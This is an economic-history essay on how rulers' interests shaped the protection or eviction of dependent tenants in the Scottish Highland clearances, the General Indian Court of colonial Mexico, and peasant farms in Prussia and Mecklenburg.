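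On the west coast and in the islands, the kelp industry made tenants useful as laborers. They cut seaweed from the rocks and burned it to produce alkali for making soap and glass. Wars with France kept out foreign competitors, and by 1815 the industry employed 25,000 to 30,000 people in the region. To house them, landlords broke up the old townships, where tenants had farmed jointly, and laid out crofts by the shore. The crofts were too small to feed a family, so tenants had to make kelp to pay the rent. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion, an employer gets cheaper labor by making workers' alternatives worse, and the small crofts had much the same effect.

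Selkirk doubted that landlords gained as much from this as they supposed. Kelp-making took only a few weeks a year, and to keep the workers for the rest of the year, landlords had to let land to them below its value. He thought the clear beneficiaries were the tacksmen and other local men who hired labor, because they paid low wages while the landlord lost rent. Many landlords lived elsewhere and relied on estate managers who had farms and businesses of their own, so landlords got their advice about how many tenants they needed from people who profited from a crowded estate.

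### The Passenger Vessels Act of 1803

Nearly 30,000 Highlanders emigrated to North America in the peacetime years between 1763 and 1815. Some historians see this as a protest against the landlords' plans, and others say fear and coercion drove people out. Landlords were alarmed because they were losing recruits and cheap labor. The Highland Society, which represented landed interests, sent the government three reports on emigration and took credit for the law that followed.

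The Passenger Vessels Act of 1803 set minimum standards for emigrant ships, supposedly to protect the passengers. Ships had to have two tons of capacity for each person, including babies. According to Selkirk, this was nearly double the room the government gave its soldiers at sea. The Act also required several pounds of meat a week for every passenger. The Society had asked for seven pounds, although one survey of the Highlands had found farming families that ate less than five pounds in a year. The fare to Canada had been £3 or £4 and rose in some cases to £10 or more after the Act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Passenger Vessels Act 1803*.

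Selkirk was arguing a case, but Cameron also concludes that the landlords used humanitarian concern to hide their real motives. It is less clear how many people the Act kept at home. Selkirk expected it to stop few, because tenants could sell their livestock to pay the fare, though he recognized that cottars, the poorest class, had little to sell. He also described a landlord on the island of Barra who, when his tenants prepared to leave in 1802, hid his regret and offered to help them find a ship. The tenants then dropped the plan.

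### Sheep and the writ of removal

In the glens, sheep farming threatened the tenants. Farmers from southern Scotland had found that the Cheviot and blackface breeds could live on Highland hills, and the growing textile industry needed wool. One shepherd could look after about 600 sheep. In winter the flocks needed the sheltered low ground where people lived and grew crops, so a large sheep farm and a populous township could seldom share a valley.

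Chiefs found the rents from sheep farming hard to resist. On the Glengarry estate in Inverness-shire, where large removals of tenants to make way for sheep began in the 1780s, total rent rose from £732 in 1768 to £4,184 in 1802. Selkirk doubted that anyone could name a case where the old tenants had matched what a sheep farmer would pay.

Sheep farming raised one of the amounts in the bookkeeping condition, what the land could earn in another use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a township pays £50 a year and costs the landlord nothing, and that nobody else would pay more than £40 for the land. The landlord gains by keeping the people. If a sheep farmer then offers £120, the landlord will keep them only if a penalty for removing them, or a belief that he should keep them, matters more to him than £70 a year. Some landlords did make sacrifices on this scale. Selkirk wrote that many had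 accepted less than half of what their land was worth. He also thought some of them enjoyed having a large following or wanted to go on raising recruits, so we can't attribute all of the lost rent to duty.

Landlords faced almost no legal penalty for evicting tenants. Most small tenants had no lease and held their land from year to year. To remove them, a landlord only had to obtain a writ from the local sheriff court, whose officers then served it. Authorizing evictions was the court's main role in the clearances. Landlords could also remove subtenants, who paid them nothing directly and made up a third to a half of the people on some estates. English landowners had to follow complicated procedures to enclose land, and peasants in many parts of Europe, though not in Mecklenburg, had stronger rights against eviction.

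The largest removals took place in Sutherland, in the far north. The county had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. Devine estimates that the Sutherland estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people to the coast between about 1810 and 1825, while Cameron puts the figure at nearly 10,000 between 1807 and 1821. In 1814 an old woman named Chisholm died after an eviction in the valley of Strathnaver. Prosecutors charged the estate's agent, Patrick Sellar, with culpable homicide, but the court acquitted him. Cameron thinks a conviction might have changed the policy of many landlords.

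The estate planned for the people it evicted to live by fishing and industry in new coastal settlements. Sutherland's population grew from 20,774 in 1755 to 25,518 in 1831. This makes sense if landlords still expected to profit from the people they evicted. A landlord who moved a township to the shore could rent the valley to a sheep farmer and also sell the kelp or fish produced by the tenants he had moved. But the tenants' safety now depended on the prices of those goods.

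### When the kelp price fell

After the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, the army sent its soldiers home and foreign alkali returned to the market. Later the government cut the duty on salt, from which chemical works could make a substitute for kelp. The price of kelp fell from about £10 a ton in 1810 to £3 13s. in 1828.

Those prices are real, but the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a family pays £2 a year in rent and makes one ton of kelp, which costs the landlord £3 in wages and freight. In 1810 the landlord makes £9 from the family's kelp and rent. If he spends £1 a year on the family's needs and a sheep farmer would pay £4 for the croft, he gains £4 a year by keeping the family. By 1828 he makes only £2 13s. from them and would gain £2 7s. a year by removing them. The price of kelp has fallen by less than two thirds, but his profit on it has fallen by more than nine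 tenths.

The families had done nothing differently. Landlords had encouraged them to crowd onto the coast, where they now lived mainly on potatoes and wages from seasonal work in the Lowlands. Estate reformers began to call them "redundant", which Auer, in *Emigration*, describes as one of the reformers' favorite words. The landlords who had wanted the restrictions on emigrant ships now lobbied for help in sending people away, and Parliament lifted the restrictions in 1827.

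Potato blight ruined the crop in 1846, and in some places hunger lasted ten years. Tenants who had once brought in money now needed to be fed. Parliament had reformed poor relief in 1845, and landlords, who largely paid for it, feared that able-bodied people would also become entitled to it. A law meant to protect the poor therefore gave landlords another reason to evict them. This can happen whenever a law makes a ruler pay for dependents but leaves the ruler free to remove them.

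Many tenants now faced eviction whether or not they accepted their landlord's offer of a paid passage overseas. Some landlords pressured tenants by seizing the cattle of those in arrears or refusing famine relief. In 1851 Parliament provided cheap loans for landlords to send people abroad, and a society founded the next year helped landlords who would pay a third of the fare. One landlord called it insanity to miss this chance of "getting rid of our surplus population". Devine estimates that landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people emigrate between 1846 and 1856. On Barra, where the landlord had coaxed his tenants into staying in 1802, a new owner, John Gordon of Cluny, removed 132 families in 1850.

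English kings had reversed themselves in the same way when Henry III forbade Jews to leave and Edward I later expelled them. In both cases, dependents could not threaten to leave when doing so might have won them better terms, and by the time they were free to go, the threat was worthless. The assisted passages still had some value, since emigrants who reached Canada or Australia may have fared better than they would have starving on a croft, but many had not chosen to go.

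### How much choice landlords had

Devine finds that the Highlands before the clearances were very poor even by Scottish standards, with frequent shortages and widespread destitution, although later writers sometimes imagined that people there had lived in comfort. A royal commission in the 1880s concluded, according to a summary in The Times, that people's average welfare was as great as it had ever been. That average leaves out everyone who had emigrated or died. It also doesn't show whether landlords had kept their side of the bargain, since a family could eat as well as its grandparents did and still have lost its land.

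Some landlords tried to improve their estates without removing anyone. An account reproduced by Electric Scotland, a history website, praises Sir George Stewart of Grandtully, who gave tenants time to learn new methods and enlarged farms that were too small. This was easier in the southern and eastern Highlands, where mixed farming needed more workers and could employ many of those who lost their holdings. On the northwest coast, few other jobs existed after the kelp industry collapsed.

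Others spent heavily to keep their tenants alive during the famine. Norman MacLeod of MacLeod, a clan chief on Skye, bought so much food for his people that he ruined himself. His case is good evidence that belief could make a landlord protect people at a loss, but not indefinitely, because a landlord without money has to sell or hand over the estate.

Debt weakened the protection chiefs gave their tenants. Many chiefs had borrowed to live like southern aristocrats, and when one became insolvent, trustees often took over the estate. Their duty was to the creditors, regardless of how the chief felt about his tenants. The trustees who ran Lord Macdonald's lands on Skye carried out the evictions at Boreraig and Suisnish between 1852 and 1854, in which more than 100 people lost their homes. A ruler's sense of obligation can thus stop protecting dependents while he is alive and still feels it.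 This doesn't excuse landlords as a class, since extravagance had caused much of the debt.

### The crofters' agitation and the Act of 1886

Highlanders resisted the clearances as early as 1792, when a crowd tried to drive the sheep out of Ross-shire and eastern Sutherland. In 1849 more than 600 people opposed evictions at Sollas on North Uist. Devine argues that only sustained resistance like that of Irish peasants might have held the landlords back, and that such resistance was rare in the Highlands before 1860.

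Tenant resistance became much better organized in the 1880s. Crofters on Skye withheld rent and occupied grazing land they said was theirs. In April 1882 a crowd at the Braes stopped sheriff's officers from serving writs and then fought the police who came to make arrests. The government used a gunboat to arrest protesters elsewhere on the island. London newspapers reported these events to a public that had grown more sympathetic to Highlanders. Parliament had already given small tenants in Ireland new rights in 1881.

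In 1883 the government appointed a commission under Lord Napier, a retired imperial administrator. History Workshop's *Radical Books* notes that four of the commission's six members were landowners. The commission held 71 meetings and heard 775 people, according to ScotlandsPeople's *Napier Commission*, a guide from the national archives. Some crofters asked for assurance that their landlord would not evict them for speaking. Many said they had an inherited right to stay as long as they paid their rent. The commissioners acknowledged this belief but noted that the law had never supported it.

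The Napier Commission's report of 1884 proposed giving crofting townships legal status and the right to claim more land from the landlord. It would have offered long leases only to tenants who paid at least £6 a year in rent, which excluded most of the poorest. Critics in Parliament objected to the report as a whole. In a House of Lords debate that November, recorded in Hansard, one peer argued that Highland farms were more equal in size than those in the best Lowland counties. The government thought the commission's scheme impractical, and crofters thought it too weak.

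Landlords had represented most Highland constituencies, but crofters gained the vote in time for the 1885 election and replaced many of them with their own candidates. In June 1886 Parliament passed the Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act. Crofters in seven Highland and island counties could now keep their holdings as long as they paid the rent, and could leave them to their heirs. If they gave up a croft, they could claim compensation for improvements. A new Crofters Commission could set fair rents and settle disputes.

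Under the Act, the state enforced protections for tenants. For a century it had been strong enough to restrain Highland landlords, but it had sent officers and soldiers to carry out their evictions. It began to protect crofters after they became voters and made the old policy expensive to enforce. Until 1885, landlords controlled the Highland seats, so crofters, like England's Jews in 1290, had no voice in Parliament. This helps explain why the Act came so late. Large evictions had become much less common after the mid-1850s, so by 1886 the law mostly protected the people whom landlords had left in place.

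The 1886 Act left out many of those who remained in the Highlands. Cottars and squatters got no security, although some had told Napier that their families had paid rent on recognized holdings for generations. Small tenants in the rest of Scotland had to wait until an Act of 1911, according to the Scottish Government's *The land of Scotland and the common good*. Nor did the 1886 Act return any of the land that landlords had cleared. In the Sutherland parish of Farr, which includes much of Strathnaver, seven farmers paid £5,810 of the £6,492 in farm rents when Napier's commission reported, and 293 crofters and cottars paid the rest. The crofters now had secure tenancies, but sheep farms still occupied most of the parish. Protests continued, and the government sent more troops.

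## Indigenous communities and the General Indian Court of New Spain

From 1592 to 1820, Indigenous villagers in colonial Mexico could bring claims against Spanish landowners before the General Indian Court, a special court in the viceroy's palace. A small yearly levy on the villagers covered their lawyers' fees. Highland tenants during the clearances, by contrast, usually went to the sheriff court because their landlord wanted an eviction order. The General Indian Court served a crown that had conquered Indigenous people, taxed them and made them work, so it shows how much legal standing can do for dependents with very little political power.

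### Why the crown wanted the court

Spain's first American colonies, in the Caribbean, destroyed their own workforce. Settlers there held encomiendas, which entitled them to demand labor and tribute from particular Indigenous communities. The Laws of Burgos of 1512 limited what they could demand, and in 1518 Charles V declared that Indians able to live in their own towns were his direct vassals. Neither measure gave anyone the means to make settlers obey. By the mid-1520s, violence, overwork and epidemics had wiped out the islanders (Owensby 2011, *Pacto entre rey lejano y súbditos indígenas*).

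The same thing then began to happen in Mexico, on a far larger scale. The historian Woodrow Borah and two colleagues estimated that the Indigenous population of central Mexico fell from 25.2 million in 1519 to under 1.1 million in 1605, according to *Woodrow Borah, Justice by Insurance*, Carrillo's review of Borah's 1983 history of the court. Owensby starts from a lower figure, about 20 million, but on either estimate the crown was losing most of its new subjects.

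Owensby argues that Indigenous subjects, more than silver or land, were the colony's real wealth, and that everyone with power in Mexico wanted control of them. Settlers and mine owners wanted cheap labor, and the crown wanted people who would pay tribute. The king also worried that if the holders of encomiendas gained complete control over the Indigenous population, they might turn into an aristocracy that no longer needed him. He had few officials in Mexico and was an ocean away, so he could not easily find out what settlers, or his own officials, were doing. Villagers knew and had good reason to report it. The political scientist Edgar Franco-Vivanco calls them the crown's ideal "whistleblower" in Broadstreet's *Indigenous Agency Under Colonization*.

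The crown also had religious and legal reasons to protect Indians. In 1534 the theologian Francisco de Vitoria wrote that they were as truly the emperor's vassals as if they had been born in Seville. Around 1550 Bartolomé de las Casas defended their capacity to govern themselves against Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who thought them natural slaves. The debate had no official winner, but by about 1560 the crown had settled on a position closer to Las Casas's. Indians would pay tribute, run their own towns and be free to sue before Spanish judges. Lawyers also classed them as *miserables*, or wretched persons, a medieval term for people, such as widows and orphans, to whom a king owed special care and quick justice.

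It is hard to say how much these beliefs mattered on their own, because the policies they supported mostly served the crown's interests too. The New Laws of 1542, which closely followed Vitoria's lectures, were meant to abolish the encomienda, but settlers resisted and the crown could not carry out the laws.

### How a claim went through the court

Viceroy Luis de Velasco II set up the court in 1592. According to Burkholder's *Juzgado General de Indios*, it could hear suits between Indigenous people and suits that Spaniards brought against them, and it also took many complaints by Indigenous people against Spanish officials and clergy. Other courts could hear the same cases, so villagers had some choice. Individuals could bring claims, but towns did so more often. Towns made up about half of the complainants in the historian Lesley Byrd Simpson's notes on 1,893 claims from 1589 to 1688. Officials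 were the defendants in 36 percent of these claims and local Spanish elites in 15 percent. Simpson recorded no defendant in many of the rest.

Every Indigenous person liable for tribute paid half a real (a sixteenth of a peso) a year to support the court, whether or not they used it. Borah called this legal insurance. A village with 160 tribute payers paid ten pesos a year and could then bring a claim without hiring a lawyer.

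Someone in the village usually wrote the claim as a petition, and a representative carried it to Mexico City. The court's salaried solicitors, who worked at tables along the palace corridors, then took it up. The viceroy presided over the court and could settle many matters by decree, without a trial. Contested cases could go to the judges of the Audiencia, the colony's high court, which also heard appeals.

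In the 1550s the viceroy received Indigenous petitioners in person. By 1598 a successor was complaining that it was undignified for the king's representative to hear trivial disputes in public like an ordinary judge. Premo, Ramnath and colleagues describe in *The Everyday Materials of Colonial Legal Spaces* how the viceroys then withdrew and left most decisions to a legal adviser. Doormen let no more than two petitioners at a time up the back stairs. The court's authority still came from the viceroy, but most villagers now dealt with it through agents and written documents.

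A successful claim often ended in an *amparo*, or order of protection. As Premo explains in *Half Real* (2022), this left any contested litigation to the high court's judges. In the meantime, a local official could be ordered to protect what the villagers held. In one surviving record, villagers receive protection for their possession of a mountain, land and water. This mattered to farmers because a village that lost its fields while waiting for a verdict might have no harvest that year. But a provincial magistrate often had to carry out the order, and villagers complained most about magistrates and other officials.

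### Which claims succeeded

Franco-Vivanco (2021), in *Justice as Checks and Balances*, studied when the crown took the claimants' side, using catalog summaries of 30,747 documents linked to the court. A program searched the summaries for key terms to identify the subject of each claim (land, mistreatment, taxes or community affairs) and whether the outcome favored the Indigenous side. As a check, students classified a random sample of 3,000, with three students assigned to each document. The students found favorable outcomes in about 25 percent of claims, while the program found them in only 13 percent. The students agreed only moderately with one another, and less about outcomes than about whether a claim concerned land. The program probably missed many victories, so its figures are more useful for comparing groups of claims than for estimating how often villagers won.

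Claims about land were about 11 percentage points more likely to succeed than claims about other things, after allowing for differences between provinces and periods. Claims of mistreatment did about 4 points better, while claims about taxes did 3 points worse and those about community affairs 6 points worse. This is roughly what we would expect from a ruler who wanted to keep tribute payers alive and on their land without collecting less from them. The court, like the Exchequer of the Jewry in England, was more useful against third parties than against the ruler.

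The crown's need to restrain settlers also seems to have affected its rulings. Franco-Vivanco measured the strength of local elites by the share of a province's Indigenous people living under encomiendas. In the central provinces, land claims were 19 percentage points more likely to succeed than other claims where elites were strong, and 8 points more likely where they were weak. Franco-Vivanco also divided claims by merit. Weak claims from provinces with strong elites succeeded 20 percent of the time, about as often as strong claims from provinces with weak elites (19 percent), although an impartial court would have considered only merit. Strong claims from provinces with strong elites succeeded most often, at 27 percent. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because merit is hard to judge from a short summary two or more centuries later.

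Population loss may have mattered even more. Land claims were 25 percentage points more likely to succeed than other claims in provinces where the Indigenous population was shrinking, but less than 6 points more likely where it was growing. Within the shrinking provinces, the advantage was 26 points where elites were strong and 20 where they were weak, a difference that could be due to chance. Franco-Vivanco emphasizes the balance of power between crown and elites, but the figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that the crown was running out of taxpayers.

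The evidence mostly suggests that claimants did not produce these patterns by sending the court only the kinds of claims it tended to favor. Villagers did not bring more claims of a given kind after earlier ones had succeeded, and provinces that used the court heavily won about as often as those that rarely did. Powerful defendants may also have kept some villagers from suing, in which case the study probably understates how much the crown favored claims against strong elites.

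### Protection after 1700

The court still served Indigenous people in 1750, but it did less for them than in 1650. Land claims had an advantage of 18 points before 1700 but only 3 afterward, and the advantage for claims of mistreatment disappeared. Favorable rulings in general became less common under the Bourbon kings, who took the Spanish throne in 1700. Some of the apparent fall could come from changes in how clerks worded rulings, since the program relied on particular terms.

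Franco-Vivanco suggests several reasons for a real decline. The Bourbons wanted a stronger bureaucracy that could control local elites without relying on villagers' complaints. They also took over community funds that had helped pay for trips to court, and they cared less about the king's old role as mediator. The Indigenous population was also recovering.

This recovery could weaken protection, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a village pays 200 pesos a year in tribute, and a landowner who seized its fields would pay the crown an extra 30. If the villagers die or scatter, the crown loses 170 pesos a year, so it has good reason to stop the seizure. If they survive as laborers on the landowner's estate and keep paying tribute, the crown gains 30. Dispossession and overwork threatened the tribute itself in the sixteenth century, but in the eighteenth the crown could keep its taxpayers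 even when a village lost its land.

The crown enforced the villagers' legal standing as long as doing so helped it against settlers and officials. The Prussian crown likewise had its own reasons for protecting peasants against lords. An enforcer's self-interest can support a right for longer than goodwill might, and it does not depend on each new king being kind. But the villagers could not make the crown keep enforcing their rights once it could get what it wanted in other ways.

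### Borah's judgment and the limits of the court

The court gave Indigenous plaintiffs a cheaper, quicker and simpler procedure than Spanish settlers had. Borah concluded that it probably protected them more often than not, because its designers meant it to favor them. Burkholder agrees that it helped to restrain provincial governors, and adds that Indigenous people preferred it to the alternatives.

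Carrillo finds the history impressive but points out that Borah never established how often Indigenous litigants won. Many records omit the result, and Borah did not follow cases through their appeals to the Audiencia. Borah's breakdown of the court's business covers only two months in 1784, when 43 percent of cases concerned property, 38 percent were other complaints against Spaniards and 19 percent were disputes among Indigenous people. Claimants also abandoned many suits, and Borah thought they had either settled informally or run out of resources. The court helped villages that dropped a suit because the landowner had backed down, but not those that could no longer afford to send people to the capital. Some court officers also demanded illegal fees, although the half-real levy had already paid for their services.

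Distance kept many people from suing. Most claims came from the central provinces. Fewer were filed in the autumn, probably because villagers could not leave the maize harvest to travel to Mexico City. Only 42 surviving claims came from Yucatán, which had its own system. In the north, most cases went to a separate high court in Guadalajara.

Enforcement was also uneven. In 1798 the Mixe of one village in Oaxaca, who had legal title to their land, complained that Zapotec neighbors had burned their crops. Their Spanish magistrate wrote on their behalf to the magistrate of the neighboring district, who tore up the complaint.

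*The Legal Origins of Economic Development in Mexico* (Galan 2024) offers some evidence that judges with more resources protected villagers better. The study compares places on either side of the boundary between the high courts of Mexico City and Guadalajara. The Mexico City court had twice as many judges and a military escort, while judges in Guadalajara were more exposed to local bribery and threats. Indigenous people on the Mexico City side brought more property disputes and were much more likely to win their appeals, though the estimated difference of 81 percentage points seems too large to take literally. The two sides also had different governors, so the courts may not explain the whole difference.

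Even where the court worked well, it regulated exploitation but did not end it. Villagers still owed tribute and labor, and they could not legally move to another village without permission, so they had little chance of bargaining for better treatment by threatening to leave. Franco-Vivanco tested whether successful claims slowed population loss and found only a weak association. If the share of favorable rulings in a province rose by 10 percentage points, the chance that its population would shrink in the next decade fell by about half a point.

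Provinces with more successful claims also had fewer riots, which could mean that villagers who got justice had less reason to revolt. But in a further test, riots tended to come before increases in the share of successful claims, so the crown may sometimes have been giving in to unrest. In 1692 rioters burned much of the viceroy's palace, and the fire reached the Indian court.

### Equality before the law and the loss of village land

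The court closed in 1820, when Spain restored a liberal constitution that made Indigenous people citizens under the same law as everyone else. Mexico became independent the next year and kept the principle of legal equality. Indigenous people no longer owed a special tribute, and the law stopped treating them as permanent wards, but they lost the lawyers their levy had paid for and the quick route to the viceroy. A village and a large landowner could now use the same courts on the same terms, which favored whoever could pay for a long case.

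The Lerdo Law of 1856, named after the finance minister Miguel Lerdo de Tejada, went further by barring corporations from owning most kinds of land. The liberals were thinking mainly of the Church, but villages that held land in common were also corporations, so they had to divide it among individuals or sell it. They could then no longer go to court as its owners. Galan notes that the state privatized communal land without giving peasants a system of titles they could enforce.

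Some villagers remembered the old arrangement as protection. In June 1865 people from Ayotzingo wrote to Maximilian, the Austrian archduke whom a French army had made emperor of Mexico, asking him to protect "poor defenseless Indians like us". Ramírez Bañuelos (2021) reads the letter as an appeal for the fatherly care the villagers associated with colonial rule. Petitioners have to flatter the recipient, so the letter is better evidence of what villagers thought would persuade an emperor than of how well the crown had treated them.

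The court's closure was probably not the main cause of the later losses. Its protection of villages had already been weakening for more than a century, and the Lerdo Law came 36 years after it closed. Results also varied a good deal by region under the same national laws. Yannakakis (2022) writes in *Taking the Courts to the Fields* that most Indigenous municipalities in Oaxaca kept their land throughout the colonial period and beyond, while settlers in other regions had dispossessed many communities long before 1820.

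Colonial rulings continued to help some villagers after the courts that made them were gone. Galan found that people on the Mexico City side of the old boundary used colonial titles to defend their land in the nineteenth century. By 1910, small and medium-sized landholders were 27 percentage points more common there than on the other side. The area also had fewer peasant rebellions between 1821 and 1887, and most such rebellions began as land disputes. The study covers the edge of the Guadalajara district, not the villages around Mexico City, but it suggests that a good title could still protect land after the ruler who had enforced it was gone.

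Keeping the court open might not have saved the land. The crown had backed villagers partly to stop settlers from becoming too powerful, but after independence landowners and their allies held much of the power in government. Judges who answered to them would have had little reason to rule as the viceroys had in 1600. Closing the court made village land easier to seize, because villagers lost cheap lawyers and a recognized way to complain as a community. But they were hurt more by losing the crown, which had gained from protecting them, and then by a law that abolished the kind of ownership they had been defending.

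## Peasants in Prussia and Mecklenburg

Like the Spanish crown in Mexico, the kings of Prussia gained from protecting villagers against powerful landowners, because the kings taxed peasant farms and recruited peasants' sons into the army. The dukes of Mecklenburg, on the Baltic coast north of Brandenburg, had less to gain and much less power. Noble landlords in both countries wanted to remove peasants and add their fields to the lord's own estate, a practice Germans later called *Bauernlegen*. Most of Prussia's larger peasant farms survived, but on Mecklenburg's noble estates nearly nine out of ten peasant farms disappeared between the seventeenth century and 1860.

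Peasants in this region usually held their farms from a lord and paid for them partly by working on his fields. Nobles sold grain and livestock to western Europe, so they could earn more by farming more land themselves. They still needed workers, but a family could do the work without a farm, living in a cottage with a garden. A lord could therefore take a peasant's farm and keep the peasant as a laborer.

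### Frederick II's ban on absorbing farms

In August 1749, Frederick II of Prussia banned landholders throughout his lands from absorbing peasant farms, in an edict titled *Daß keiner von Adel, noch andere Vasallen*. He wrote that the country lost subjects when nobles, monasteries and others let peasant farms lapse and took over the taxable fields. The edict required them to put a new peasant family on any farm that fell vacant. Anyone who absorbed a farm had to pay 100 ducats to a fund for disabled soldiers and restore the farm at his own expense.

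Some lords had offered to keep paying a farm's taxes if they could absorb it. Frederick forbade this too, so he evidently wanted to keep the peasant families as well as the tax revenue. But the ban protected peasants as a class more than any particular family. Where tenants had no hereditary right, a lord could still choose which peasant took over a farm.

An example with invented numbers suggests how hard such a ban was to enforce. Suppose a lord would gain 160 ducats over the years by absorbing a farm. If officials catch him at once, he loses 160 ducats, 60 to restore the farm and 100 for the fine. He still gains on average if the chance of being caught is less than one half. Frederick tried to raise that chance by promising informers secrecy and a share of the fine. District officials who failed to report a violation within a year and a day had to pay 100 thalers.

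Six years later, lords in the Prignitz, a district of Brandenburg, were still absorbing farms. Frederick II complained in *Memorandum to the Administration of Electoral Brandenburg on the Landlord-Peasant Relationship* (1755) that they had done so under the pretext of founding new enterprises. Some had settled poorer people on the land and treated them as serfs, and most of these settlers soon ran away. District officials had exempted their own properties from the duty to provide transport and shifted it onto others, including the king's tenants.

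Frederick ordered his provincial administration to put peasants back on all the absorbed farms, as free people with contracts their heirs could take over. He also wanted fixed rules for the labor and payments that lords could demand, based on local custom or, failing that, on that of neighboring districts. Lords could not claim an old right to demand whatever they liked. He told the administration to dismiss the guilty officials after a short inquiry.

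In the memorandum, Frederick wrote that the general welfare came before private interests and that he would not let nobles suck his subjects dry. He did not mention taxes or recruits. Those fiscal and military reasons come from the document's modern editor, though the 1749 edict had already referred to taxable land and the number of subjects. Frederick had recently fought Austria for the province of Silesia, and the Seven Years' War began in 1756, so he had good reason to care how many taxpayers and soldiers he had. His fatherly language may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of a binding ideology, because protecting peasants also served his interests.

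Competition among rulers helped Prussian peasants because their king had rivals abroad. Unlike the rulers who had competed to tax Jews in German cities, he was also strong enough at home to stop nobles from using up his tax base.

### Evictions in Mecklenburg

Mecklenburg's dukes had lost most of their power over the nobility. According to Bilguer's *Über die Entwickelung der ländlichen Besitzverhältnisse* (1885), a conflict between Duke Carl Leopold and the estates, the assembly of landowners and towns, ended only after troops from Hanover and Brunswick occupied the duchy. The two states charged more than 1.1 million thalers for this and took whole districts as security. Prussia, which had also sent troops, took four more districts.

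The law gave peasants on noble estates little protection. An early seventeenth-century ordinance required them to give up their land when the lord asked for it, even if they had held it since time immemorial. Nobles, however, obtained a rule that 30 years' possession secured their own fiefs. A 1654 law on servants confirmed serfdom and allowed owners to sell serfs along with an estate, according to the Virtuelles Museum zur Geschichte Mecklenburgs und Vorpommerns' *Agriculture 1650 up to 1700*. Evictions peaked in the 1730s and 1740s, when landlords cleared peasant holdings to make room for a system from Holstein that alternated crops and pasture on large fields.

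In April 1755, a few months before Frederick's memorandum, the duke and the estates agreed on a constitution. It confirmed the lords' right to evict peasants and take their farms. According to *Politics 1750 up to 1800*, from the same online museum, the only exception was that they could not clear entire villages. Lords got around this by removing some of a village's peasants each year. Bilguer cites a count of 49 villages that lords cleared between 1756 and 1783 in breach of the agreement. Duke Friedrich Franz argued that merging even single holdings could impoverish and depopulate the country, but he could not make the nobles stop.

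The tax system also gave the dukes less reason to intervene. Nobles' original land was exempt, while former peasant land was supposed to be taxed. To avoid sorting out which was which, the dukes and nobles assumed that half of each noble's land was former peasant land. A noble with ten units of land therefore owed tax on five, whether peasants farmed eight of the ten or none. The nobles also guaranteed a minimum number of taxable units for the whole duchy. As a result, the dukes' revenue from this tax hardly changed when nobles absorbed more peasant farms.

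Some serfs escaped to Prussian Pomerania, where Frederick was offering settlers good terms after the Seven Years' War. Siemon's *Sociální a právní důsledky zrušení nevolnictví v Meklenbursku* describes this flight and the severe laws under which the authorities returned and punished those they caught. Competition between rulers helped the serfs who got away, but it did not lead Mecklenburg's landlords to offer better terms to those who stayed, since force could keep many of them there, as in the Russia Domar describes.

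Mecklenburg abolished serfdom in 1820. Until then, lords owed their laborers and peasants year-round work and care in sickness and old age. Siemon points out that after abolition, lords could save money by keeping only the workers they needed every day and hiring others at busy times. Under the new law, courts could evict former serfs who had found no other place to live and send them with their families to the state workhouse. To keep the workhouse from overcrowding, the government later had to make landlords provide housing and work.

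Landlords kept much of their hold over the workers they wanted. Constantine explains in *Keeping Workers Working* that resident laborers had to commit to one estate for a year at a time and could give notice on only one day. Estate owners used their seats in the assembly to block changes to such laws. In 1862 the government finally limited evictions, but an owner with six peasants could still remove three.

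### How many farms disappeared

For noble estates in Mecklenburg-Schwerin, the larger of the two Mecklenburg duchies, Bilguer gives these numbers of peasants with farms:

| Date | Peasants with farms |
|---|---|
| Seventeenth century | 12,000 |
| 1755 | 4,900 |
| 1794 | 2,490 |
| 1860 | 1,388 |

The number fell by about half in the 39 years after the 1755 agreement, and by 72 percent between 1755 and 1860. Bilguer took the figures from Moritz Wiggers's 1864 book *The War of Annihilation Against the Peasants in Mecklenburg*. Wiggers was not neutral, but Bilguer says the numbers came from official records. The first number has no exact date, and the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 emptied many farms, so we cannot attribute the whole early decline to eviction.

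Estimates of the land involved are even rougher. Bilguer says about 75,900 hectares of peasant land disappeared between 1755 and 1860, or about 22 hectares per farm. One authority he cites gives that as the usual size of a farm, and another gives half as much. Some estates had never been surveyed. An official list of 1885 has 1,483 holdings, but it includes smallholders' plots, so it does not show that the number of peasant farms recovered.

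These figures also cover only the nobles' estates, which made up about 43 percent of the duchy. The duke's own domain was nearly as large, and many peasants kept farms there, so Mecklenburg as a whole did not lose almost all of its peasant farms.

The most useful estimates for Prussia come from Universität Münster's *Die Agrarreformen, 1770–1870* (2019), a set of lecture notes that draws on recent archival studies. The peasants' share of the land fell by 13 percent between 1816 and 1867. The number of peasant farms fell by 4 to 10 percent, depending on the province. On Mecklenburg's noble estates, the number of peasant farms fell by 44 percent between 1794 and 1860. The periods don't match, and the Prussian figures omit the first years after 1807, but these differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

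Earlier Prussian counts are harder to use. Kölling (1999), in *Agrarstatistik der Provinz Brandenburg 1750-1880*, writes that agricultural statistics are a particular difficulty in reconstructing Germany's economic history. The survival of peasant farms after 1816 fits the view that Frederick's ban worked, but this evidence is indirect because the ban had most of its effect before then.

### What Prussian peasants paid for freedom

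Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, and Prussia lost more than half of its territory in the peace, according to *Die Fürsorge der Hohenzollern für die Landwirtschaft in dem 19. Jahrhundert*. The government hoped that freer markets in land and labor would help the country recover. Its edict of October 1807 immediately freed peasants with secure rights to their farms, and it freed all remaining serfs by November 1810 (*The Prussian “October Edict” of 1807*, translated in German History in Documents and Images).

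The same edict loosened the ban on absorbing peasant farms. A lord who could not afford to restore and maintain his peasant holdings could now merge them or add them to other land, once serfdom had ended on the estate and provincial officials agreed. If the tenant had a hereditary right, the lord first had to buy it or end it by other legal means. Many peasants thus became easier to remove at the same time as they gained the right to leave. The Münster notes describe the looser ban as a concession to the nobility.

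In 1811 the Prussian government set out how peasants could become owners of their land. According to *The Prussian Regulation Edict of 1811*, hereditary tenants would give up a third of their land to the lord and other tenants half, unless the two sides agreed on another form of payment. A hereditary tenant with 30 hectares would keep 20, and any other tenant with 30 would keep 15. In return, they would no longer have to work for the lord, apart from a few days at harvest or sowing.

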